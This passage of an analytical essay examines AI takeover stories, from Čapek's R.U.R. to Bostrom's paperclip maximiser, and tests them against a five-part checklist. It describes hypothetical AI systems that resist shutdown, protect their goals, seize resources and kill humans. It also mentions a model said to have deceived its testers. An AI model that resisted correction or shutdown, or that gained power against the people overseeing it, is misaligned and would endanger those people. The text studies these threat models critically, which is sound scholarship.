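# AI takeover stories: whether they are coherent and what social purposes they serve

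## What a takeover story claims and how to test it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain so much power that humans, against their wishes, can no longer direct their collective future. Playwrights and film-makers have told stories about it for about a century. Philosophers, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies now tell them too, usually as warnings. Public debate tends to mix two questions about these stories. The first is whether machines could do what a story describes. The second is what purposes the story serves for the people who tell, hear or oppose it, such as raising money or influencing legislation.

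Whether a takeover story is true and what social purposes it serves are independent questions. Suppose a company that builds flood walls warns a town that its river will flood. The warning helps sell walls even if the river never floods, and whether it floods depends on the rain and the shape of the valley. Proving that the company profits from the warning doesn't show whether the river will flood.

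Writers define "takeover" differently. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word for AI systems that actively seize power. He excludes cases where a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else, or where AI makes the world too complicated for anyone to steer. Accounts also differ on speed. Older ones mostly describe a sudden seizure, while *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, describes a newer class of scenarios in which humans lose control gradually. The definition above covers both speeds. It excludes a dictator with an AI army, because a human is still in charge, and a handover that people freely choose.

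An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. To book a flight, for example, it might search for options, compare prices and pay. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Takeover and existential catastrophe overlap but are different. People might reverse a takeover after ten years, and an asteroid could end humanity without any AI involved. A takeover would still make existential catastrophe more likely because, as Bales points out, people who care whether humanity survives currently make many of the decisions that matter, and a takeover would remove that safeguard.

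### From power gained to power lost

Most of the literature on takeover tries to show that AI systems might soon acquire vast power. Bales noticed that this leaves out a step, because humans wouldn't necessarily lose their own power as a result. Whether they would depends on what "power" means.

"Power to" is the ability to bring about an outcome, while "power over" is the ability to make others do or accept something. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains a great deal of power to do things, as do the patients who recover, and nobody has to lose. Power over others always involves someone who is subject to it, but that person may be no worse off. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to call these players disempowered. Only illegitimate power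 over someone inherently takes something away from that person.

One quick argument for alarm is invalid because it uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and AI systems will gain power, so humans will lose it. The first premise is true of illegitimate power over others. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to gain power is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. That claim is about power to do things. Bales here follows Joe Carlsmith's account of power-seeking, which defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective.

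Bales thinks that the argument can be repaired, at a price, and he offers two ways of doing it.

One way to repair the argument is to say that a system with large aims might seek power over people to make them work for it, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. But a system that is too weak could not get such power, and a system far stronger than people would gain little from their work and have little to fear from their resistance. So the repair requires a "Goldilocks zone" of middling capability, and Bales leaves open whether one exists. It also requires force to work better than trade. Nations often buy what they could try to conquer, because even the winner of a war suffers losses. People under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with some systems against others. Bales grants that trade can itself be a form of control,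 as critics say of the Bretton Woods institutions and of China's Belt and Road Initiative, but a takeover argument based on this would need further steps.

The other repair doesn't require power over people. Gaining power to do things can leave others with less of what they need, as theft does, although a new mining technique may leave more metal for everyone. This loss could happen even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to the machines, so the repair doesn't need the Goldilocks zone. It does need a goal without a natural stopping point, which Bales calls "broadly-scoped". A trading program that must make as much money as possible, forever and by any route, has such a goal, while one that must advise on a single trade within the next minute does not. The second program would have little use for other people's resources, such as farmland.

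Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss people could suffer: domination, which is subjection to illegitimate power; incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a decent life; and disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over where civilisation goes. Takeover in the sense used here is closest to disenfranchisement, but the two don't match exactly. In one of Bales's cases, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs its own affairs while AI systems fill the rest of the galaxy. He counts that as disenfranchisement, though he is unsure whether to call it disempowerment, and people in that world might reasonably say that they still direct their own future.

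Bales considers the likelihood of a takeover unsettled. He thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if one accepts the assumptions of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both imagine radically superhuman systems with unbounded goals. But he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and leans towards scepticism. The paper mostly sets aside interactions among many AI systems, a gap that matters for later cases. Bales does note that many modest systems might together strip people of resources, as locusts strip a field, even if none of them were ambitious.

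### Who can dominate

Domination has a more exact meaning in republican political theory, which equates freedom with having no master. Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated when they are subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that power is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* uses the example of a bicycle to illustrate the forms of interference. Someone can run over the bicycle, which removes the option of riding it; slash a tyre, which replaces riding now with riding after a repair; or tell the owner that only idiots ride such bikes, which misrepresents the option.

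The standard example of domination is the slave of a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave is still unfree because his treatment depends on the master's goodwill. In Pettit's view, an outside check on the master would change this, but a promise to behave would not. Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI, arguing that even a friendly AI would be our master. A takeover story can therefore describe domination even if no one in it is injured.

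Critics such as Marilyn Friedman find the definition too broad. She objects that any strong person has the capacity to overpower a weaker neighbour, and that it seems silly to say that the strong dominate everyone they meet. She would count only actual or attempted interference. Pettit's defenders can reply that the definition covers only what someone could do without risk of penalty, so it excludes a strong neighbour who would be punished for interfering. That reply seems the better one for AI, since it focuses on whether anyone can still correct or shut down the system rather than on how clever the system is.

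Another dispute is whether only agents, meaning beings that act on purposes, can dominate. Pettit says yes. The usual counterexample is Václav Havel's grocer in communist Czechoslovakia, who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. By doing so he both obeys the system and extends its reach, though no particular person seems to be giving him orders. Frank Lovett answers with the example of a society whose law permits slavery but which has no slaves yet. He thinks domination begins there only when masters acquire slaves, so the law enables domination but does not itself dominate anyone.

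In the thought experiment closest to this subject, Gwilym David Blunt imagines a legislator who builds automatons that nobody can reprogram, sets them to enforce his will against a subordinate group, and dies. The legislator can't be the dominator because he is dead. The automatons are too simple to be agents, and the privileged group neither wrote the laws nor controls the machines. If there is domination here, the system itself must be doing it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, Blunt concludes that domination without agents is conceivable but impracticable for now. People who tell stories about machine masters are therefore committed to one of three claims, which they seldom state: that the machines are agents, that systems can dominate, or that the real masters are the people behind the machines.

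### Five requirements

This report uses its own working checklist of five things a takeover needs to compare stories as different as a stage play and a company's incident report. Other authors would divide it up differently.

1. **An aim at odds with human control.** Hatred isn't necessary. A program that must keep a factory's output as high as possible has a reason to prevent a shutdown, because a stopped factory makes nothing.
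2. **Planning ability.** A chess program looks many moves ahead, but only on the board, and has no plan for the person who pulls out the plug. A takeover needs plans about the world outside the task, including how people will respond.
3. **Means of acting in the world.** Robots and weapons would do, and so might a bank account or a persuasive telephone call. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving a hostile AI.
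4. **Coordination among systems.** A strike fails if half the workers turn up. A thousand AI systems in a thousand firms likewise have little joint power unless they act together, and they may have different goals. (A single system that could do everything by itself would escape this requirement, and a story that relies on one has to make it believable.)
5. **Upkeep of the machines afterwards.** Computers need electricity and spare parts. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone at a stroke would probably doom itself.

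RAND has a comparable list. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer concluded that it would not be easy for AI to wipe out the species. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the underlying RAND report says an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, a connection to key physical systems that run on software, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Most of these match the five. Persuasion falls under means of acting, and coordination has no separate entry in RAND's list.

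The larger difference is that the RAND list tests stories of extinction rather than takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that loss of control would come first, and that an AI that already ruled could order some people to kill others, without any hurry. Whether or not that forecast is right, a story can fail as an account of extinction and still pass as an account of takeover. The upkeep requirement stops a machine from killing the engineers it needs at the power station, but not from paying or threatening them, which is the situation in Bales's Goldilocks zone. The AI Impacts argument is therefore a strong objection to stories of sudden massacre but hardly any objection to stories of a slower takeover in which an AI rules living people.

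### Coherence and likelihood

A story can be coherent in three senses. It is logically coherent if it contains no contradiction. A plot in which the machines kill every human and then put the survivors to work fails this test. A story is psychologically coherent if one system could have all the traits the story gives it. A machine that cares about nothing, including its own survival, yet deeply resents its makers is hard to believe in as one mind, even if the plot is logically coherent. A story is practically coherent if each step could be carried out given the physical limits and human opposition we know. The five requirements mostly concern practical coherence, though having an aim and being able to plan also bear on psychological coherence.

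None of this shows how likely the story is. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the United States government could detect and respond to AI emergencies, gives a detailed takeover story but says that this particular scenario "on its own seems quite unlikely" and offers it only as an illustration. In the story, AI agents do research on new weapons, and a system releases one or more pandemics, which are followed by famine. The system also works on robotics, nanomachines and chip manufacturing to rebuild the infrastructure it needs.

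A careful story can still be improbable because the chances of its steps multiply. Suppose a plot has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole plot succeeds is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. With five more such steps, it falls to about 11 per cent. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture, but can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

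The chance of some AI takeover can be much higher than the chance of any one takeover story. If there were a hundred separate routes to takeover, no two of which could both happen, and each had a chance of one in a thousand, the chance of some takeover would be 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the example shows only that refuting one story doesn't refute the general claim, which needs evidence of its own.

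A story that contradicts itself can't be true, and a story with an impossible step can't happen as told. A story that passes the tests may still be unlikely. Practical coherence can also change over time, since a step that nobody could have carried out in 1920 may be routine a century later.

### What a story does

A social function here means an effect that a story has on a group or institution, intended or not. The idea comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wanted to stop his colleagues from confusing why people do something with what results from it. In *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), he called the consequences that people intend and recognise manifest functions, and those they neither intend nor recognise latent functions. Merton used "function" only for consequences that help a group or person to adapt, but the term here also covers harmful effects.

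Merton's main example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. Meteorologists agree that it brings no rain, and an observer might write it off as superstition. Merton thought this was name-calling that explained nothing. The ceremony gathers the scattered members of the group for a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of being one people even though the belief about rain is false. He also mentions a propaganda campaign that is meant to stir up patriotic feeling but also makes many people afraid to disagree with official policy, and he cites George Herbert Mead's observation that hostility to the lawbreaker unites citizens whom other interests divide. A hostile machine might serve as a common enemy in the same way, but someone would need to provide evidence that it has.

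Showing that a takeover story serves a social purpose takes several kinds of evidence. It helps to know who tells the story, to whom, and who would gain if the audience believed it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how organisations picture the future of AI, provides useful questions: who wins and loses in the future a text describes, and does the text treat that future as inevitable or leave room for human choice? The answers don't show whether the text had any effect. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that common narratives shape decisions about technology and will eventually have material consequences. That is plausible, but each case needs its own evidence of those consequences.

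The strongest evidence is therefore a change in beliefs, spending or law, together with reason to think it would not have happened without the story. Gain alone is weak evidence, because people profit from stories they did not tell and did not need. In the flood example, one would want to compare the company's sales before and after the warning, and ideally also look at sales in a similar town that never heard it. Such comparisons are rare for AI. The best available evidence is often a document in which a legislator or donor gives the story as a reason, but people's stated reasons are sometimes not their real ones.

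### When the speaker's interest counts

Knowing what a story does for its tellers does not show that it is false. Judging a claim false because of where it came from or whom it benefits is called the genetic fallacy. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the case of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a survey shows that she will lose her seat otherwise. Her motive is poor, but her position may be correct. Similarly, if she had taken the position even though it lost her campaign donations, one might admire her courage, but it would still be a mistake to infer that she was right.

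Klement thinks that a belief's origin is sometimes evidence of whether it is true. If a belief comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, that is a good reason to think it true. A bad origin is much weaker evidence that a belief is false. If someone forms a belief by consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives arbitrary answers to yes-or-no questions, the toy's answer is evidence neither for nor against the belief, since the toy is right about half the time. A bad origin would be evidence of falsehood only if the source were wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks that such sources are uncommon.

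A speaker's interest in a claim can weaken the support their word gives it, but rarely does more than that. The size of the effect depends on whether the speaker is offering testimony or an argument. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates the two: a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar's argument is valid or invalid whoever makes it. Suppose the head of an AI company testifies that an unreleased model deceived its testers in a trial no outsider could inspect. If the company gains when the public thinks its models are formidable, listeners have a fair reason to discount the report until someone independent has seen the records. But if the same person argues from published results that such models will be hard to control, anyone can check the results and the reasoning, and the company's interest has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

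Real warnings usually mix the two. A speaker with a stake in the outcome can also mislead using only true premises, by leaving out the inconvenient ones. The remedy is to look for what is missing. The stated premises may still be true, and so may the conclusion.

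## The robot revolt in Čapek's play R.U.R.

The word "robot" comes from a play about a takeover. The Czech writer Karel Čapek finished it in 1920, and it was first staged in January 1921. The National Theatre in Prague had planned to open it, but an amateur company in Hradec Králové ignored instructions to wait and performed it first. Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own* reports that the company paid a heavy fine. The play was later translated into more than thirty languages. "Robot" derives from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. English editions differ, and Blackbird (2022) notes that translators cut a long speech by the last surviving human. The account below follows the version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923).

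### From cheap labour to extinction

An old physiologist named Rossum discovers a substance that behaves like living matter, and tries to build a man from it to prove that God is unnecessary. After ten years of work, he produces a creature that lives for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, then takes over and designs a strong, intelligent labourer who wants nothing. To cut costs, he leaves out everything a worker could do without, including the enjoyment of music and the wish to go for a walk.

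When the play opens, a company on a remote island is selling these robots for $150 each, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. One robot replaces two and a half workers and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, so factories that don't buy them will go out of business. Harry Domin, the general manager, agrees that every human worker will lose their job, but he welcomes this because he expects goods to become almost free within ten years and people to spend their lives perfecting themselves.

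Ten years later the plan has gone wrong. American workers rebelled and smashed the robots, and people gave the robots guns to put the rebellion down. Governments then bought robots as soldiers and fought many wars with them. Human births have stopped, and Dr Gall, the company's head of research, offers only one explanation, that people have become superfluous. Universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering more robots.

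Gall has also secretly changed some of the robots. Helena Glory, who came to the island to liberate the robots and stayed to marry Domin, asked Gall to give them souls. He couldn't, but over three years he altered the "irritability" of a few hundred. One of these is Radius, who works in the library. He smashes some statues, refuses to work and tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. Company rules require the staff to grind up any robot in this state, but Helena has him spared, and he later leads the attack on the island.

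The revolt begins with an organisation of robots at Le Havre. They seize weapons, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and issue a manifesto ordering robots everywhere to kill all humans, save the factories and mines, and then return to work. The managers still expect to win, since nobody can make robots without old Rossum's manuscript. But Helena had burned it that morning, hoping to close the factory so that children would be born again. The robots capture the power station, cutting the current to the managers' electric fence, and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

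A year later the robots are dying out. They cannot have children, and their factory produces only shapeless lumps. Eight million have died since the revolt, and within twenty years none will be left. They offer Alquist the whole earth for the formula, but he never knew it. The only hope is a pair of Gall's robots who are each willing to die for the other. Alquist names them Adam and Eve and sends them out into the world, an ending that can be read religiously.

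### Testing the revolt

Stepney (2019) takes the play's robots literally, as a science fiction reader would, and examines how their world works. On this reading, most of the story is coherent, and the hardest requirement to meet is the first, that the robots have an aim at odds with human control.

An ordinary robot has no such aim. When Domin orders his typist Sulla to the dissecting room to prove that she is a robot, she is ready to go. Missionaries and anarchists have preached to the robots for years without effect. Young Rossum's design therefore rules out a rebellion, and Čapek has to change it before the robots can revolt. The traits Gall adds are recognisably human. Radius despises people who "do nothing but talk", sweats with fear at the threat of death, and later justifies the massacre by telling Alquist to read history. Helena had hoped that robots would hate people less if they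 were more human, but Domin replies that nobody can hate man more than man.

Busman, the business manager, objects that Gall altered only one robot in a million, so the change cannot matter. He blames the number of robots, and says that demand, not management, decided how many the company made. Their numbers are a good explanation of why the robots win, but not of why they fight, since contented robots wouldn't rebel however many there were. Gall's changes and the robots' numbers explain the revolt better together. Ordinary robots obey orders, as robot soldiers did when they killed 700,000 civilians, so a few hundred resentful leaders could command the rest. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* likewise describes the humanised robots as leading the revolt, although Čapek never explains how they got the others to obey.

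Čapek also leaves room for an earlier cause. Before Gall's secret experiments, robots occasionally threw down their tools and gnashed their teeth, a fault the company called "Robot's Cramp". The managers thought it was a breakdown, but Helena saw it as evidence of a soul. A London reviewer in The Spectator (1923) traced the change to another of Gall's projects, which gave robots the capacity for pain so that they would stop damaging themselves. The reviewer took this pain as the beginning of consciousness. In all of these accounts, robots become dangerous by becoming more like people. Later writers tried to do without this step, most famously Nick Bostrom, who described a machine that destroys humanity while feeling nothing about it.

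Humans give the robots the means to revolt. By the time of the revolt, robots already serve as soldiers and crew the ships, so they have little left to conquer. They can also coordinate easily, because they all come from one factory and can understand one another. Domin sees this too late. He plans to build "National Robots" in every country, with different colours and languages, and to teach them to hate each other.

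Čapek is less careful with numbers. If a few hundred robots were altered, and they make up one in every million, then there are a few hundred million robots. Yet Hallemeier, another manager, says that robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, which would mean that only a few hundred thousand people are alive. The world's population was nearly two billion when Čapek wrote. The mistake matters little to the plot, since several hundred million armed robots could probably defeat a population that had given up both work and soldiering.

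The robots fail the requirement of upkeep, and Čapek builds his whole last act on that failure. They can keep the power on without human engineers, and they mine a billion tons of coal in their first year. But they don't know how to make more robots, and they have killed everyone who might have worked it out again. Their planning was not absurd, because the secret was written down in a strongbox on the island, and they would probably have captured it if Helena had not burned it. Their extinction therefore depends on a coincidence, although they had relied on a single document from the start.

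The humans might have died out even without the revolt. Jordan points out in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* that people were doomed before Radius led anyone, because they had stopped having children. Čapek gives no mechanism for this, and it is biologically the least plausible part of the story. But it means that the violent takeover adds to a slower loss, in which everyone can see the danger and nobody with the power to stop production has a reason to do so.

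### What Čapek and his readers took it to mean

Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots. After a public discussion of the play in London that included George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, he replied in the Saturday Review that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", as Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* records. In the same magazine he called the play a comedy of science, about a product of the human brain that has escaped the control of human hands. Old Rossum represented the materialism of the nineteenth century, and young Rossum the modern scientist who cares only about production. In a newspaper column, Čapek (1935) wrote that he had meant his rebels, "striving for a soul", as a protest against a superstitious faith in machines, but that the public had preferred to imagine metal robots. He claimed only "the honor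 that he was defeated".

By Čapek's own account, then, the play was a warning about people, meant to make audiences doubt industrial progress. Some readers took it that way. Jordan reads it as an attack on mechanisation and on the efficiency movement before the First World War, which measured workers by output. In *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937), George Orwell praised the ending as a picture of mechanical progress pursued for its own sake (quoted in Hurst, *Robots and Democracy*, 2024). The epilogue supports Orwell's reading, since nine million spindles run day and night, the robots have no room left for what they have made, and they have no good answer when Alquist asks whom it is for.

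In *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, the Czech novelist Klíma argues that the play's revolutionary is Domin, the manager, although the robots could be read as the revolutionary working class and their manifesto to "Robots throughout the world" sounds communist. Domin wants to abolish poverty and toil at one stroke, and that wish to remake the world brings on the disaster. Alquist, who would rather lay one brick than draw up a grand plan, speaks for Čapek's distrust of upheaval at a time when many of his literary friends had taken up slogans from revolutionary Russia. Radical critics answered that this attitude left people with no way to end injustice. Klíma thinks Czechoslovakia's violent history proved Čapek right, but he also sees the quarrel between Domin and Alquist as one Čapek had with himself. That seems fair, since Domin gets some of the play's best speeches and never repents.

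### The fear of a slave revolt

Several scholars think that stories of robot revolt replay an older fear, that of masters who lived among slaves. Kevin LaGrandeur's 2011 article *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* starts from Aristotle's remark that masters would need no slaves if tools could work by themselves. It finds the same mixed feelings across tales of artificial servants such as the golem, a clay figure brought to life. The power that lets a servant extend its master's reach might also let it escape the master's control. Gregory Jerome Hampton's 2015 book *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* argues that American culture imagines robots much as it once imagined slaves, as human-shaped property that does the work its owners avoid. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's 2019 paper *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*,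 a survey of 300 fiction and non-fiction works, pairs the hope that AI will give its owners dominance with the fear of an uprising, since people want a servant clever enough for any task who will still go on serving.

R.U.R. fits this reading closely. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some robots, Domin corrects her and says it bought them. She belongs to a league that campaigns for the robots' freedom, as abolitionists did for slaves. Domin's plan for National Robots also has a precedent. Richard Ligon, an Englishman who lived in Barbados in the 1640s, asked why slaves who outnumbered their masters did not rebel. He answered partly that the planters kept weapons from them, and partly that they came from different parts of Africa and could not understand one another. The robots' owners had armed them and let them share a language.

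The way the revolt starts fits the reading of the robots as slaves, even though enslaved people needed no scientist to make them resent slavery. Slaveholders often claimed that their slaves were content until outsiders stirred them up. After Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, the governor of Virginia blamed northern agitators. Čapek's robots are likewise docile until a well-meaning campaigner intervenes, and then they massacre humans. The scientist's change to the robots makes their psychology coherent, but it is also the detail that most resembles a slaveholder's excuse.

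Other features of the play fit this reading badly. Rebels in slave societies mostly fought for freedom, and many fled to found their own settlements, whereas the robots exterminate their masters and go straight back to work. The reading doesn't explain the audience's sympathies or the end of human births, which better fits another fear on Cave and Dihal's list, becoming obsolete. A story that expressed only a master's fear would be unlikely to give moral authority to Alquist, who blames the managers and their dividends for everything. The slavery closest to Čapek was serfdom, which the Habsburg monarchy had abolished in Bohemia in 1848, so an explanation based on American plantations needs some adjusting to apply to him.

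The slave-revolt reading has more trouble with an older takeover story that contains no revolt. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving, with humans doing the selecting, and would end up as our masters. They would treat us rather well, as we treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on us for their maintenance and reproduction. Butler recommended, perhaps not seriously, destroying every machine at once. His story meets the upkeep requirement by keeping people alive to do the work. Slavery is still relevant to it, since master and servant trade places, but nobody rises up. The slave-revolt reading is therefore a good explanation of one plot, but not of the fear of machines in general.

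### On screen and in public opinion

When Isaac Asimov began publishing robot stories in 1940, he was already tired of plots in which robots destroy their creators. In the introduction to his 1964 collection *The Rest of the Robots*, he complained that writers influenced by Frankenstein and Rossum had repeated this plot over and over. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". Asimov thought of robots as engineered products that would have safeguards, like other dangerous tools, and in 1942 he gave his own robots three built-in laws, the first of which forbids harming a human being. His complaint is fair to stories whose robots rebel only by convention, but less fair to R.U.R., where the manufacturer's safeguard is that the robots have no desires, and an employee removes it without telling anyone.

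Film and television kept the rebellious servant. Jordan hears echoes of the play in the Terminator films, in HAL 9000, the ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and in the replicants of *Blade Runner*. The replicants are the most like Čapek's robots. They are artificial workers of flesh and blood who live four years, and they come to Earth to demand more life from the man who designed them. In the translation that Jordan quotes, Radius also complains that mankind gave the robots too little life. HAL is less like the robots, because he kills most of his crew after learning that they may disconnect him, not out of a grievance about servitude.

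Screenwriters dropped most of the play's economics. The shareholders, and the governments that cannot stop ordering robots, have few counterparts in *The Terminator*, where a defence computer starts a nuclear war on its own. Automated factories survive that war and go on producing killing machines, with little explanation of how they are maintained. *The Matrix* does explain what powers its machines, but the explanation, that they use human bodies for energy, makes no physical sense because a body uses up more energy in food than it gives back.

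It is hard to establish whether such stories shape what people believe about AI. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed a representative sample of the British public. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Of eight common stories about AI, the ones about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight caused more excitement than concern. People could have given these answers because films had taught them about AI, because they had read the news, or simply because they disliked the idea of a machine more powerful than themselves.

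Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's 2018 paper *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* came closer to a test, with a survey experiment on autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons, and among heavy viewers the link was stronger when the researchers mentioned popular culture before asking about the weapons. The researchers controlled the reminder but not which films people had seen, so people who already distrusted armed machines may have chosen different films.

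Other results suggest the opposite. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues asked 379 older adults in 2016 which robots they remembered from films and other media, and those who remembered more were less anxious about robots. In a 2015 field experiment, Martina Mara and Markus Appel had some visitors read a science-fiction story before they met a humanlike robot, and the readers found it less eerie than people who had received plain information. Fiction can evidently change how people react to a robot in the short term, and the direction of the change probably depends on the story. None of these studies shows that a story of revolt makes its audience expect one. They were also all done before chatbots became widespread, when most people had met a talking machine only in fiction.

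## Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and the objections to its mind

Čapek had to make his robots more human before they could revolt, but the best-known takeover story in philosophy has no such step. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible becomes superintelligent, meaning it far outperforms people in almost every field, and turns the world and everyone in it into paperclips. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström tells a longer version in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, in which the machine plans to convert the whole Milky Way, works out that people will try to stop it, and so decides to wipe them out.

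### Two theses and no hatred

The argument behind the story has two parts. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in a 2012 paper. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" is a geometric term for lines at right angles, such as the axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't determine its position along the other. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates the idea with chess computers, which differ enormously in strength but all have the same goal. The thesis doesn't imply that a superintelligent machine would be likely to care about paperclips, only that its intelligence wouldn't rule this out.

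The other part is instrumental convergence, the claim Bales examined that agents with different goals would seek the same means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list of these means as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The paperclip machine would make no paperclips if someone switched it off, and fewer if someone reprogrammed it to minimise them, so it has reason to stay on and protect its present goal. More metal, energy and intelligence would let it make more paperclips. Little of this reasoning depends on paperclips. Bostrom thinks a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would also have reason to gather resources without limit and remove anything that threatened it.

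The paperclip maximiser would destroy people because they are in the way and are made of matter it can use, not because it hates them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, makes this point in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It compares such a machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them because it is better at seizing limited resources. Its real example of harm without malice is the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty code made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million. The program was efficient at something its programmers had not intended. People were able to stop it, though, which might not be true of a superintelligent machine.

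The story is logically coherent, since it contains no contradiction. It is harder to say whether it is psychologically coherent, because it requires one system to combine a superb understanding of the world with a goal that almost any thoughtful person would give up. Most of the philosophical objections concern that combination.

### Searle on machines without desires

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books in 2014. He concluded that computers rising up to kill us "all by themselves" are not a real danger. His argument can be set out like this:

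1. A superintelligence could set out by itself to destroy us only if it had real motives for doing so.
2. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. Therefore no computer could set out by itself to destroy us.

Searle's case against conscious computers comes from his "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching symbols. His answers convince the people outside that he knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer running a program is in the same position.

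He accepts that appropriate behaviour is often enough. If a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious. But people who worry about a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" are worrying about its motives, so he argues that those motives have to be real. He grants that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human they recognised, but denies that machines could do it from beliefs and desires of their own. He even denies that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess, since it knew nothing, not even that it was playing.

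Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger lies in what a machine does. Google worked hard on the safety of its self-driving cars, although nobody thinks the cars are malicious. A machine that ran the world economy could do far more damage, for example by modifying the people whose approval it was supposed to earn. Hibbard also objects to Searle's remark that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong. This is a little unfair, because Searle was talking about attempts to build an artificial brain, where the remark is reasonable, but Hibbard's main point doesn't depend on the objection.

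Häggström accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Searle has admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function as desires, even if it felt nothing. Häggström calls these "z-desires", after the philosopher's zombie, a being that acts like a person but has no inner life. Since people can form new desires, sometimes terrible ones, the duplicate must be able to form new z-desires, including one to wipe out humanity.

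His other example, a chess program, needs no artificial brain. The program looks some moves ahead and scores each resulting position. The score depends on many numerical settings, which the program adjusts by playing fast games against versions of itself and keeping the settings that win. It might come to give a high score to positions that combine a certain arrangement of pawns with two rooks on the c-file, one of the columns of the board. It would then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. The opponent still has to deal with the rooks, even if Searle insists that this is only a z-desire. In the same way, a paperclip machine could select killing humans as a step that raises its score.

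MIRI makes a similar point by imagining someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about, and wouldn't much care whether it met a philosopher's definition of a chess player. MIRI also points out that Bostrom had already addressed this objection. His definition of superintelligence takes no position on consciousness. An endnote names Searle and says that "true intentionality" is irrelevant to the book's concerns, though Searle's review mentions neither passage.

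These replies succeed, because Bostrom's story doesn't require real malice, or even real desire in Searle's sense. MIRI concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan and model other minds as well as people do. If so, and if machines can't be conscious, the paperclip machine could never become capable enough to be dangerous. But Searle can't use this argument, because he grants that a computer could match all human behaviour. His view matters more for how we describe the disaster. If the machine is not an agent, on Philip Pettit's theory it cannot dominate anyone, and the end of humanity would be an industrial accident for which the builders were responsible.

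### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon object to the argument's logic. They reconstruct it as follows:

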